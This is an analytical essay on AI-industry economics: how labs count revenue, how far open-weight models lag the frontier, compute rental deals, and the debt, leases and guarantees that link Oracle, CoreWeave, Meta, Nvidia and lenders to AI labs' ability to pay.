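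OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion by its own accounting and $70 billion by Anthropic's method. The dispute over this difference matters less for suppliers than for share prices. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company. The compute costs $40, the cloud company takes $40, and the lab keeps $20 under either method. A lab using Anthropic's method reports $100 of revenue and $40 of compute costs, while a lab using OpenAI's pre-2026 method reports $20 of revenue and no compute costs.

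Both labs have the same $20 to spend on research and other bills. But the first lab appears to earn $2.50 for every dollar of compute, because its revenue includes the cloud company's cut, which isn't a compute cost. The larger revenue figure is a reasonable measure of how much customers spend on a lab's models, and so of its market share, but the smaller one is safer for judging whether the lab can pay a landlord. Anthropic's ratio of 1.72 is also somewhat higher than it would be if the company counted only its share of sales through the clouds.

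OpenAI's shortfall makes its fundraising terms important. *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI cut the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion while trying to raise about $30 billion. The lower valuation makes little difference by itself, since raising $30 billion would mean selling 2.4% of the company instead of 2.1%. OpenAI can easily cover a $15 billion gap as long as investors will buy at close to these prices.

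Investors might become less willing to fund the labs if they compare what Anthropic and OpenAI have achieved with their money. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic had 37 cents of annualized revenue for every dollar it had raised, while OpenAI had 16 cents. This comparison understates Anthropic's lead in one respect, because it treats all money raised as spent, and Anthropic had not yet spent most of its money. It also overstates the lead, because the labs count sales through cloud companies differently. Restating OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method would raise its figure by about 40%, to 22 cents, still well below Anthropic's.

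## How long does a lead at the frontier last?

Anthropic has promised to pay suppliers until 2045, but rivals match its models within months. It released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026, and by 4 November anyone could download a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that scored about as well. A leading lab can withstand this if it is selling a better model by the time rivals match its last one. It is at greater risk if the lead keeps passing to other companies, or if customers stop paying extra for the best model.

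### How far behind are the open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts, for each major open-weight model, the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on the Progress Index, a general measure of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because this kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

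Moonshot had already begun selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The start of sales is the relevant date for a lab worried about losing customers.

The gap in cybersecurity looks about twice as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that combines many cybersecurity tests, most of which measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

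Timing explains some of the difference, because Epoch AI published its estimate in mid-October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. But open models also seem to be weaker at cybersecurity than at other work. The evidence comes from two slightly older models that different groups tested on both. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index and puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the same two models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

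The choice of tests matters within a subject too. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on those whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If open-weight developers do more of this, or if their models do worse on unfamiliar problems, public tests make the gap look smaller than it is. Raschka's three-month figure could be too low for this reason.

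| Estimate | What the tests cover | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photos | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

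It is hard to tell whether the gap is shrinking. The studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average general gap at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI's estimate of the cybersecurity gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and narrowed over a similar period. *How far behind is open-source AI?* dates the widest gap on record, nearly ten months, to DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* dates the narrowest to around the release of DeepSeek-R1 the next month. Because estimates can differ this sharply, a trend over a few quarters is weak evidence that the gap is changing.

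Still, followers haven't fallen steadily further behind as frontier training got more expensive, contrary to what a simple version of the few-winners view would predict. On Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026.

The leaders have one reason to worry less, because a steady lag in months can hide a growing gap in ability if progress speeds up. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, and the leader on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. So the frontier had risen about 31 points in the three months since Fable 5.1, after rising no more than about 14 in the nearly three months before it. On Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, Kimi was three points behind the leader in October, but 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s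 Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Part of that change may come from Artificial Analysis revising the Intelligence Index between versions.

A lead in ability also doesn't always earn money. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with a similar ability to build cyberattacks had arrived five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the danger, so it gave up some of the sales that a five-month lead might have brought.

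### How quickly the price of an ability falls

In January 2025, Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Raschka counted 130 days between the release of the first closed model to reach R1's level and the release of R1. A customer who waited about four months could therefore save around 97%.

The saving on Kimi K3.1 Pro was much smaller. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's price as $10 per million output tokens, half that of Claude Opus 5.5, which then led the Intelligence Index by 58 points to 55. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi. The comparison with Opus 5.5 isn't quite like for like, because Opus was the better model, but it suggests that closed labs now price closer to their followers. Anthropic charged $25 for Opus 4.6 early in the year and about $20 for the much better Opus 5.5. Moonshot had also run out of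 capacity in July, so it had little reason to attract more customers than it could serve.

Two launches aren't enough to calculate a yearly rate. Token prices also don't show the cost of a finished task, since a model with half the price per token saves nothing if it uses twice as many tokens.

The amount of hardware needed for a given ability also falls quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 on many benchmarks within about two months of K3's release, with a third as many parameters. Smaller models usually cost less to run, so the price of K3's abilities probably had further to fall.

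### Do customers still pay for the best?

Whether a better model is worth twice the price depends mostly on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a coding job uses two million output tokens, so it costs $40 with Opus 5.5 and $20 with Kimi. Suppose also that Opus fails on 10% of such jobs and Kimi on 15%. The extra $20 buys a five-percentage-point lower chance of failure, which is worth paying if a failure costs more than $400. A company fixing its payment system would choose Opus, and a student building a website would choose Kimi. (The failure rates are invented.)

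Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, although open models were only a few months behind throughout. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the most intelligent model because it keeps making more valuable tasks possible, while prices collapse for tasks that open models can already do. On this account, the tasks that customers pay a premium for change every few months, and a lab that stopped improving would lose that premium.

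Parekh notes that two large customers, Microsoft and Meta, have already cut their spending on Claude. But both have their own AI models, so these cuts are weak evidence about whether ordinary companies will accept a cheaper substitute.

Shares of usage and revenue can differ widely. By July 2026, closed models from the four main American labs had only 23% of the traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace. If their tokens cost ten times as much as everyone else's on average, they collected 75% of the revenue, but if their tokens cost twice as much, they collected 37%. A falling premium would therefore sharply reduce the labs' share of revenue even if they lost no more traffic.

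The leaders' shares of revenue have also shifted. You and Bye's totals imply that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $30 billion of annualized revenue at the end of 2025, of which Anthropic had $9 billion, or 30%. By August 2026, Anthropic had about $65 billion of the $105 billion total, or 62%. If OpenAI's cloud sales were counted the way Anthropic counts its own, both percentages would be lower, but Anthropic's share would still have risen from about a quarter to more than half in eight months. Comparable shares aren't available for every lab because, for example, SpaceX's AI revenue includes rent and Google sells Gemini to businesses through its cloud division.

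### Who has joined, left or changed course

| Company | What changed |
|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Came within about four months of the frontier with R1 in January 2025 |
| Meta | Moved from open Llama models to a closed one, Muse Spark, in April 2026 |
| xAI | Became part of SpaceX and began renting computing capacity to Anthropic in May 2026 |
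| Moonshot AI | Took the open-weight lead with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 |
| Amazon | Published Ergo, the best American open-weight model, in December 2026 |
| Anthropic | Overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026, having raised about $141 billion before its $81.3 billion share listing |

Meta's change of course is the most surprising. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls Meta's Llama-2-70B, from 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. According to Epoch AI, Meta turned much more of its effort towards frontier AI in late 2025, offering top researchers very high pay and signing large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's general index, close to the 158 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out two weeks later. Heavy spending can evidently bring a company back towards the frontier, at least when an advertising business funds it.

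Most new competitors have arrived a few months behind the leaders with open-weight models, and that part of the market is crowded. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook several models, including a strong one from the phone maker Xiaomi, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Interconnects counted only four substantive providers of closed models. Getting near the frontier has been easy but taking the lead has been hard, which fits both the view that followers catch up cheaply and the view that few companies can afford to lead.

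### SpaceX rents out its chips

xAI had built one of the world's largest collections of AI chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to 600,000–700,000 Nvidia H100s. It's a useful test of what compute is worth to a company without the best model.

Using more compute didn't give xAI a clear lead. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took over seven times as many computing operations as training GPT-5, released a month later. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, with an estimated 1/86 of Grok 4's training compute. If better methods halve the computation needed every eight months, they explain less than a twofold reduction over those six months. The rest of the difference might come from wasteful training at xAI, from Moonshot learning from other labs' models, or from errors in the estimates. Epoch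 AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent capacity at its Colossus sites in Tennessee to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion, and the companies have since expanded their dealings to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, which holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX described the deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity" (quoted in The Deep Dive, *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*). SpaceX is still competing, and said in its share prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at the newer site, Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

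The price was good for the seller. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, so $15 billion a year is about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. This overstates the hourly price, because Anthropic also gets part of Colossus 2. At $3 an hour, roughly the H100 rental price in the autumn, $15 billion would pay for 570,000 H100-equivalents for a year, slightly more than both sites had at the end of 2025. Unless Anthropic got that much, it paid more than the later market price. Epoch AI also suspected a large premium. Compute was scarce in May, with hourly prices up around 30% that year, and Anthropic wanted capacity immediately.

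Rent from computing capacity has greatly improved SpaceX's finances. Its AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $2.56 billion in the second, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Three months' rent at the rate agreed in May would be $3.75 billion, about half of that revenue. Google also rents capacity, and SpaceX has bought the coding company Cursor, so Grok itself may contribute fairly little.

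So a lab can fall behind without its chips becoming worthless, and they may be worth more to a rival with more customers than it can serve. But that value depends on the rival continuing to rent them. Once the agreement's initial period is over, the 90-day exit clause means SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion of future rent at any time, 8% of the headline figure. In late November there were already reports of unsold servers and falling rents. If Anthropic's customers left for a cheaper model, SpaceX would probably lose Anthropic as a tenant just when other labs also had spare chips.

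SpaceX is still building much more. Its AI division spent $16.44 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, more than twice the division's revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Gerut cites forecasts that SpaceX's total debt will rise from about $51 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that the buildout needs customers outside the technology sector. That seems right, because renting computing capacity to other labs exposes SpaceX to the same market as selling Grok.

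### A lasting oligopoly or a changing race

In a lasting oligopoly, the same few labs would stay in front for years, newcomers would fail to join them even when profits were high, and a lab that lost the lead for a few months would keep most of its customers. In a race with changing leaders, revenue would go to whichever lab had the best model, and last year's leader could be unable to pay for next year's compute.

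The lead has changed often. On Epoch AI's index, it passed from OpenAI's GPT-5 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google again in February 2026 and back to OpenAI in March. The four leads that ended lasted 103, 23, 70 and 14 days. But the margins were tiny. OpenAI's December model beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, while the uncertainty range for each model spans about ten points. A fairer description is a tie between labs that release models at different times.

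Anthropic may have broken the tie. In June and September, its models were the first on the Progress Index to reach the levels that Raschka matched to Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it led the index again on 3 December. Six months near the top is long for this industry, but far shorter than its contracts.

So far, the membership of the leading group has changed much less than the order within it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have stayed at or near the front since 2024. xAI has partly shifted to renting out computing capacity, and Meta has returned to contention by spending heavily. A group of cheaper competitors follows about three to seven months behind.

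Labs' revenue has been less stable than their place at the frontier, and they pay suppliers out of revenue. A lender that correctly predicted in late 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic would both still be at the frontier a year later could easily have misjudged which would earn more. The few-winners view would look stronger if one lab kept its lead through 2027 while the open models' lag grew well beyond a year. If Anthropic instead lost its share of revenue as quickly as it gained it, even a lab that stayed at the frontier could have trouble paying for the capacity it ordered while it was ahead.

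## Who loses if a large AI customer cannot pay?

When a lab stops paying for compute, the company that rents it the chips takes the first loss. That company has usually borrowed money or signed leases, so the loss can pass to its lenders and landlords unless a richer company has promised to cover it. Such promises have grown so quickly that the Federal Reserve added a section on them to its November 2026 Financial Stability Report.

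### What the Federal Reserve counted

Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. According to *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026), this borrowing made up about 31% of the investment-grade debt that nonfinancial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Rating agencies consider investment-grade debt fairly safe. The Fed estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing was outstanding, but it couldn't measure private loans as accurately.

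The Fed also looked at commitments that don't appear as debt at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. These companies had more than $1 trillion of signed leases that hadn't begun and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Their ordinary debt is much smaller. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed expected it to pass $800 billion before the end of the year, while EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) has it passing that level by June.

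The $3 trillion should not be added to the $800 billion. The Fed warns that the larger figure is undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. If a company leases a building for $1 billion a year for 20 years, the undiscounted total is $20 billion, but at 6% interest the company could meet every payment by setting aside about $11.5 billion today. It also gets the use of the building in return.

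Guarantees are even less like debt, because the Fed counts them at their maximum possible cost. A company that guarantees the value of chips owes nothing if they sell for at least the guaranteed amount.

Fed governor Michael Barr drew on these figures in a speech in Milan, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). He called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value" but was still concerned about it. These obligations have grown faster than recorded debt, and their complexity makes it hard for investors to tell who would bear a loss, so they may sell everything connected with AI when bad news arrives.

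The Fed is also concerned that large companies may absorb the losses of weaker ones. A developer with a poor credit rating can borrow cheaply if Microsoft or Oracle has agreed to rent the building, and the agreement has no immediate effect on the larger company's balance sheet. A downturn could therefore cost the large companies far more than investors would expect from their recorded debts.

### When the largest tenant leaves

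Suppose a data-center owner earns $10 billion a year after running costs and owes its lenders $7 billion a year. Then a tenant that provides half of this income goes bankrupt. The other tenants still bring in $5 billion a year, so the owner needs another $2 billion a year from the space that tenant left empty to pay its lenders.

| New rent, as a share of the old | Total income | Left after debt payments |
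|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| 50% | $7.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 40% | $7 billion | $0 |
| 30% | $6.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Nobody rents it | $5 billion | −$2 billion |

At half the old price, the owner loses most of its profit but pays its lenders in full. At 30% of the old price, it defaults, even though every chip is in use and its income has fallen by only a third.

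The table's figures apply only if a new tenant moves in immediately. If the space stands empty for six months and then rents at half price, the owner earns only $6.25 billion in the first year. It would need $750 million in reserve to make its debt payments until the new rent could cover them.

If an AI lab cannot pay its rent, the amount the site's owner can charge a new tenant depends partly on why the lab failed. A rival that took the lab's customers may want the site, but if the lab failed in a price war that hurt the other labs too, they may offer less for it.

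An owner's ability to keep paying its lenders depends as much on its debt as on its rent. An owner that owed $5 billion a year instead of $7 billion could leave half the building empty and still make its payments. This is why Brill could be fairly relaxed about the largest hyperscalers, whose debts are small relative to their earnings, but Oracle's position is much less comfortable.

### Oracle stands between OpenAI and the banks

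Oracle, known for its database software, now builds data centers for AI companies. Customers have contracted to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of its services, but OpenAI accounts for about half of that backlog. In July 2026, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above junk. Microsoft has the top rating, AAA, while Alphabet has AA+ and Amazon has AA, according to *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026).

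S&P raised its forecast of Oracle's yearly capital expenditure from $60 billion to $95 billion, as 董 reports in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*, and expected free cash flow of about −$42 billion in fiscal 2027. The data centers Oracle is funding will take years to bring in revenue, and that revenue depends on OpenAI being able to pay, even though OpenAI's compute bill exceeds its own revenue.

S&P worried about what would happen to the computing capacity OpenAI uses if OpenAI failed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use the idle chips for their own large services. Oracle has less work of its own to run on them, so it would have to find other customers while still paying for the data centers. S&P accepted that OpenAI's failure would also hurt the three larger companies.

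OpenAI has promised to pay Oracle about as much as Oracle has committed to spend on leases and equipment. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of Oracle's $664 billion backlog at about 45%, or roughly $300 billion. Oracle's lease and equipment commitments also total about $300 billion, in addition to its $135 billion of debt. If OpenAI paid only half of what it promised, Oracle would lose about $150 billion of revenue over the life of the contracts, but its own commitments would stay the same.

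Oracle is already spending more than it takes in. Moltzen (2026) reports in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* that it had operating cash flow of $23.1 billion and capital expenditure of $28.5 billion, apparently for a single quarter, which leaves a shortfall of $5.4 billion. Amazon's shortfall in its September quarter was about $35 billion, but Amazon can borrow more easily and doesn't rely on one customer for half of its future sales.

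Some analysts think S&P has rated Oracle too generously. Dubitsky thinks the rating should be about six steps lower, because Oracle's debts are 9.3 times its yearly earnings and an investment-grade company should stay near three. A ratio that high presumably counts leases as debt, which is the comparison the Fed warns against. *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (Koharki, 2026) argues that S&P's own figures point to a lower rating.

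Another downgrade would force funds that are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt to sell their Oracle bonds. It would also raise the cost of Oracle's next loan just when the company needed to borrow.

Investors already charge Oracle more to borrow than they charge its competitors. During eight days of heavy borrowing in October and November, Oracle agreed to pay 8.65% on notes due in 2046. Meta agreed to pay 7.35% on notes due the same year, and Microsoft paid 6.15%. If Oracle and Microsoft each borrowed the full $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data center at these rates, Oracle would pay $950 million a year more in interest.

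The gap between Meta and Microsoft is harder to attribute to the risk that a lab won't pay, because Meta builds mostly for its own use. Microsoft's higher credit rating probably explains part of the gap, and the notes may differ in maturity.

Higher interest rates raise a company's costs sooner if it has old debt to refinance. In April 2027, Oracle has to repay $2.25 billion that it borrowed at 2.8%. If it refinances that debt at 8.65%, the yearly interest rises from $63 million to $195 million. These amounts are small for Oracle, but its interest costs also rise whenever it refinances another low-rate loan at a higher rate.

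Banks depend on OpenAI through Oracle as well. In 2025, about 20 of them lent some $18 billion to the developers of Project Jupiter, a data-center campus in New Mexico, largely because Oracle had agreed to lease it. The campus is part of Stargate, a building program that OpenAI and the investment company SoftBank led. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent. The banks would lose money only if Oracle also failed to pay or got out of the lease, and the campus was then worth less than the loans.

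Oracle made the second possibility look less remote in September 2026, when it sent the developer a force majeure notice, which reserves the right to delay payments because of events outside Oracle's control. A state official had rejected part of the project's plans that summer (Peck, 2026, *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks*). Oracle could postpone rent for up to three years if the companies agree that delays in getting power count as force majeure, according to *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (Feeley, 2026). Oracle called such notices commonplace and said the project was on schedule.

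The notice did not cancel the lease, but by Feeley's figures the price of the project's debt fell from about 90 cents on the dollar in September to about 80 cents by late October. Dubitsky still gave 90 cents in November. At 80 cents, the banks' $18 billion of loans would have been worth $3.6 billion less than their face value, even though no one had missed a payment.

Oracle's bondholders may have reason to welcome the notice. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that nobody wants to pay rent on a building that doesn't exist. But any rent Oracle postpones is income that the developer's lenders were expecting.

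### CoreWeave borrows against its customers

CoreWeave rents out AI chips and has no older business to fall back on. It owed $35.6 billion at the end of June 2026, including $13.6 billion in loans secured on chips. Those lenders release money in stages as CoreWeave installs the equipment, and can take the chips if it defaults. Holders of its unsecured bonds would be paid from whatever was left.

Borrowers repay this kind of debt with income from a few large customers. Feeley estimates that data-center lenders in general rely on four or five tenants, so lending to several data centers may spread the risk less than it appears to.

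The interest rate on CoreWeave's loans varies with the customer. In March 2026, it obtained an investment-grade loan at 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing. Later loans cost 4.5 and 5.5 points above SOFR. On $1 billion of debt, the difference between the lowest and highest of these rates is $32.5 million a year. The newest loan relies on customers with junk ratings or no rating. The chips were broadly the same, so lenders seem to care more about who will rent them than about what they would fetch at auction.

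Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, put a price on the danger. Moltzen gives the cost on 30 November of insuring $10 million of debt for five years. Suppose bondholders recover 40% of their money after a default, so that the insurance pays $6 million. At a fair price, the buyer's expected payments equal the expected payout:

upfront payment + yearly payment × expected years of payments = $6 million × probability of default

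The buyer stops paying if the borrower defaults, so the expected number of years of payments is less than five. The last column shows the solution to the equation if we ignore interest and assume the risk of default is constant.

| Company | Upfront payment | Yearly payment | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $2.3 million | $500,000 | about 64% |
| Oracle | $1 million | $100,000 | about 24% |
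| Nvidia | $156,000 | $100,000 | about 10% |

These percentages probably overstate the real chances, because sellers want a profit for taking the risk and may charge more when many investors want protection at once. The percentages also depend on the recovery rate. CoreWeave's secured lenders have first claim on many of its chips, so its bondholders might recover much less than 40%. If they recovered 20%, the same price would imply about a 50% chance of default.

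Even so, the ranking indicates that investors consider CoreWeave much more likely to default than Oracle, and Oracle more likely than Nvidia. The price of insurance against an Oracle default has also risen sharply. In July 2024, a buyer would have received $260,000 upfront instead of paying $1 million.

### How fast the chips lose value

A data-center building may last 30 years, but chips lose value much faster, so lenders who take them as security have much less time to get their money back. On a consistent measure, the rental price of Nvidia's H100 fell about 57% from its late-2023 level, according to Feeley's reading of SemiAnalysis data. Comparing the on-demand price of about $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 with the one-year contract price of $1.70 in October 2025 exaggerates the fall.

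The price of one-year contracts then rose to $2.35 an hour by March 2026. Rents climbed again during the autumn shortage before weakening in late November.

Companies that own similar equipment also disagree about how long it lasts. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years. Nebius used four years until January 2026 and now uses five. For $12 billion of servers, the yearly expense is $2 billion over six years or $3 billion over four, so choosing the longer period can add $1 billion to a year's reported profit without changing how much cash the servers bring in.

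A lender can protect itself against fast depreciation by requiring fast enough repayment. Suppose a company borrows $80 million to buy $100 million of chips, which lose about 28% of their value each year, the rate Cottier and colleagues used.

| End of year | Value of chips | Still owed with equal repayments over five years | Still owed if repayments start in year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $72 million | $64 million | $80 million |
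| 2 | $52 million | $48 million | $80 million |
| 3 | $38 million | $32 million | $53 million |
| 4 | $28 million | $16 million | $27 million |
| 5 | $20 million | $0 | $0 |

With equal repayments, the chips are always worth more than the debt. If the first repayment is not due for two years, the chips are by then worth only about two-thirds of the debt.

Even the careful lender has a margin of only about $4 million after two years. If a chip surplus halved resale values that year, the lender would be $22 million short. A surplus is most likely when large customers are cutting back, which is also when borrowers are most likely to default. Feeley's picture of lenders stuck with chips in the desert therefore depends on many customers leaving at once.

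### Who guarantees what at Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a technology company can pay for a data center without putting the construction debt on its balance sheet. A joint venture owns the campus. Funds run by the asset manager Blue Owl hold 80% of the venture, and Meta holds 20%. The project borrowed $27.3 billion by selling bonds, and the investment firm PIMCO was the main buyer.

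Meta leases the campus for an initial four years and can then renew. The lease alone would be poor security for long-term bonds, because Meta could leave long before the debt was repaid. So Meta also guaranteed the campus's residual value for 16 years.

Suppose Meta leaves when the venture still owes $22 billion and the guaranteed value is $20 billion. (The real terms are more complicated.) Different events would put the loss in different places:

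| What happens | What Meta pays | What bondholders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Meta keeps renewing | Rent | Nothing |
| Meta leaves and the campus sells for $25 billion | Nothing under the guarantee | Nothing |
| Meta leaves and the campus sells for $12 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Meta goes bankrupt and the campus sells for $12 billion | Little or nothing | Up to $10 billion |

In the first three cases, Meta bears most of the risk that the campus will lose value. Blue Owl's funds would lose their investment before bondholders lost anything, because owners get only what remains after the debt is repaid. The bonds are rated A+, a good investment grade, and Feeley thinks their buyers are in effect lending to Meta.

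Bondholders are much safer relying on Meta than on an independent lab. Meta would have to lose much or all of its advertising income before it couldn't honor the guarantee. But Meta's recorded debt doesn't include a large potential cost to its shareholders. At the end of September 2026, Meta put its maximum possible loss on all such ventures at $68.4 billion, including $41.5 billion of residual value guarantees.

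The *Financial Times* counted more than $120 billion of AI data-center spending that technology companies had moved into special-purpose vehicles by December 2025, including $20 billion that xAI was still trying to raise. Critics of Hyperion have compared it with the off-balance-sheet companies that the energy firm Enron used before its collapse in 2001. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because Meta states its maximum loss in its quarterly accounts and Enron's investors had no such warning.

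### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Nvidia has made a larger guarantee than Meta's, on behalf of a weaker company, OpenAI. OpenAI plans to lease computing capacity at the PORTS campus in Ohio from SB Energy. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia has to pay SB Energy up to $105 billion under residual value guarantees. Guarantees for other partners bring Nvidia's total to $108.5 billion.

Nvidia doesn't owe this money today, because each guarantee starts only when the lease it supports begins. The first leases should begin in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. OpenAI has also agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any payment. Feeley points out that this promise would be worth little when Nvidia needed it, because OpenAI would already have defaulted.

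The guarantee also concentrates several losses in Nvidia. If weak demand for AI caused OpenAI to default, Nvidia would lose a major customer while the chips at the campus were losing value and other customers were delaying orders. It would have to pay the guarantee out of a business that was already shrinking. SB Energy's lenders are safer than with OpenAI's promise alone, but they now depend on the health of the whole AI chip market.

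Suppliers also invest in their customers directly. Barr said that large cloud companies and chipmakers have put more than $100 billion into language-model developers and young cloud companies (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). The recipients use the money to buy chips and computing services from the same investors. This circular financing can make demand look stronger than it is.

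Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab spends $2 billion on salaries and $8 billion on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $8 billion of sales and a $5 billion profit on them, and owns shares worth $10 billion. If the lab then fails and the shares become worthless, the chipmaker writes off $10 billion. Its overall loss is $5 billion, made up of the $3 billion it spent making the chips and the $2 billion the lab spent on salaries.

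The chipmaker loses less than it invested, because most of the money came back as sales. Its shareholders and suppliers can lose more. Shareholders may have valued the company as though those $8 billion of sales would recur every year, and suppliers may have built factories to meet that demand.

Circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer, can be legitimate. A chipmaker that knows the technology well may be a sensible investor in an AI lab, and if the lab finds enough customers, the chipmaker gains from both the sales and the shares. Barr noted that these investments are a small part of the suppliers' balance sheets but provide essential funding for the companies that receive them. Those companies eventually have to replace the suppliers' money with revenue from customers.

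If suppliers stopped investing, the smaller companies would therefore be in trouble first. Other investors have already been somewhat cautious. 董 reports that SoftBank had to cut a planned loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion, because lenders found it hard to value a company without a public share price.

### Who holds the riskiest debt

Lenders to a data center often divide its debt into layers. Suppose the owner in the earlier example owes $5 billion of its $7 billion yearly payment to senior lenders, who get paid first, and $2 billion to junior lenders, who get paid second and earn higher interest in return. If the owner re-lets the vacated half at 30% of the old rent, its $6.5 billion of income pays the senior lenders in full and leaves the junior lenders with $1.5 billion, or 75% of what they are owed. If nobody rents the space, the senior lenders still get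 their $5 billion and the junior lenders get nothing.

High-yield bond funds, life insurers, private lending funds and business development companies (BDCs) hold much of the riskier debt, according to the Fed. BDCs raise money from investors, including individuals, and lend it mainly to small and mid-sized companies. Pension savers and people with life insurance may have money in this riskier debt without knowing it. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, wants the US government to stop pension funds from buying speculative data-center securities, and perhaps make them sell those they already own (*Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*).

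The riskier part of the market is growing. In October, Feeley counted about $80 billion of data-center bonds issued so far in 2026, of which $37 billion had junk ratings. Morgan Stanley expects global spending on data centers to total $2.9 trillion through 2028 and hyperscalers' own cash to cover about $1.4 trillion of it. It thinks private credit (loans from investment funds and similar lenders rather than banks or public bond markets) could supply $800 billion of the rest. Morgan Stanley arranged the Hyperion bond sale, so it profits when this kind of financing grows.

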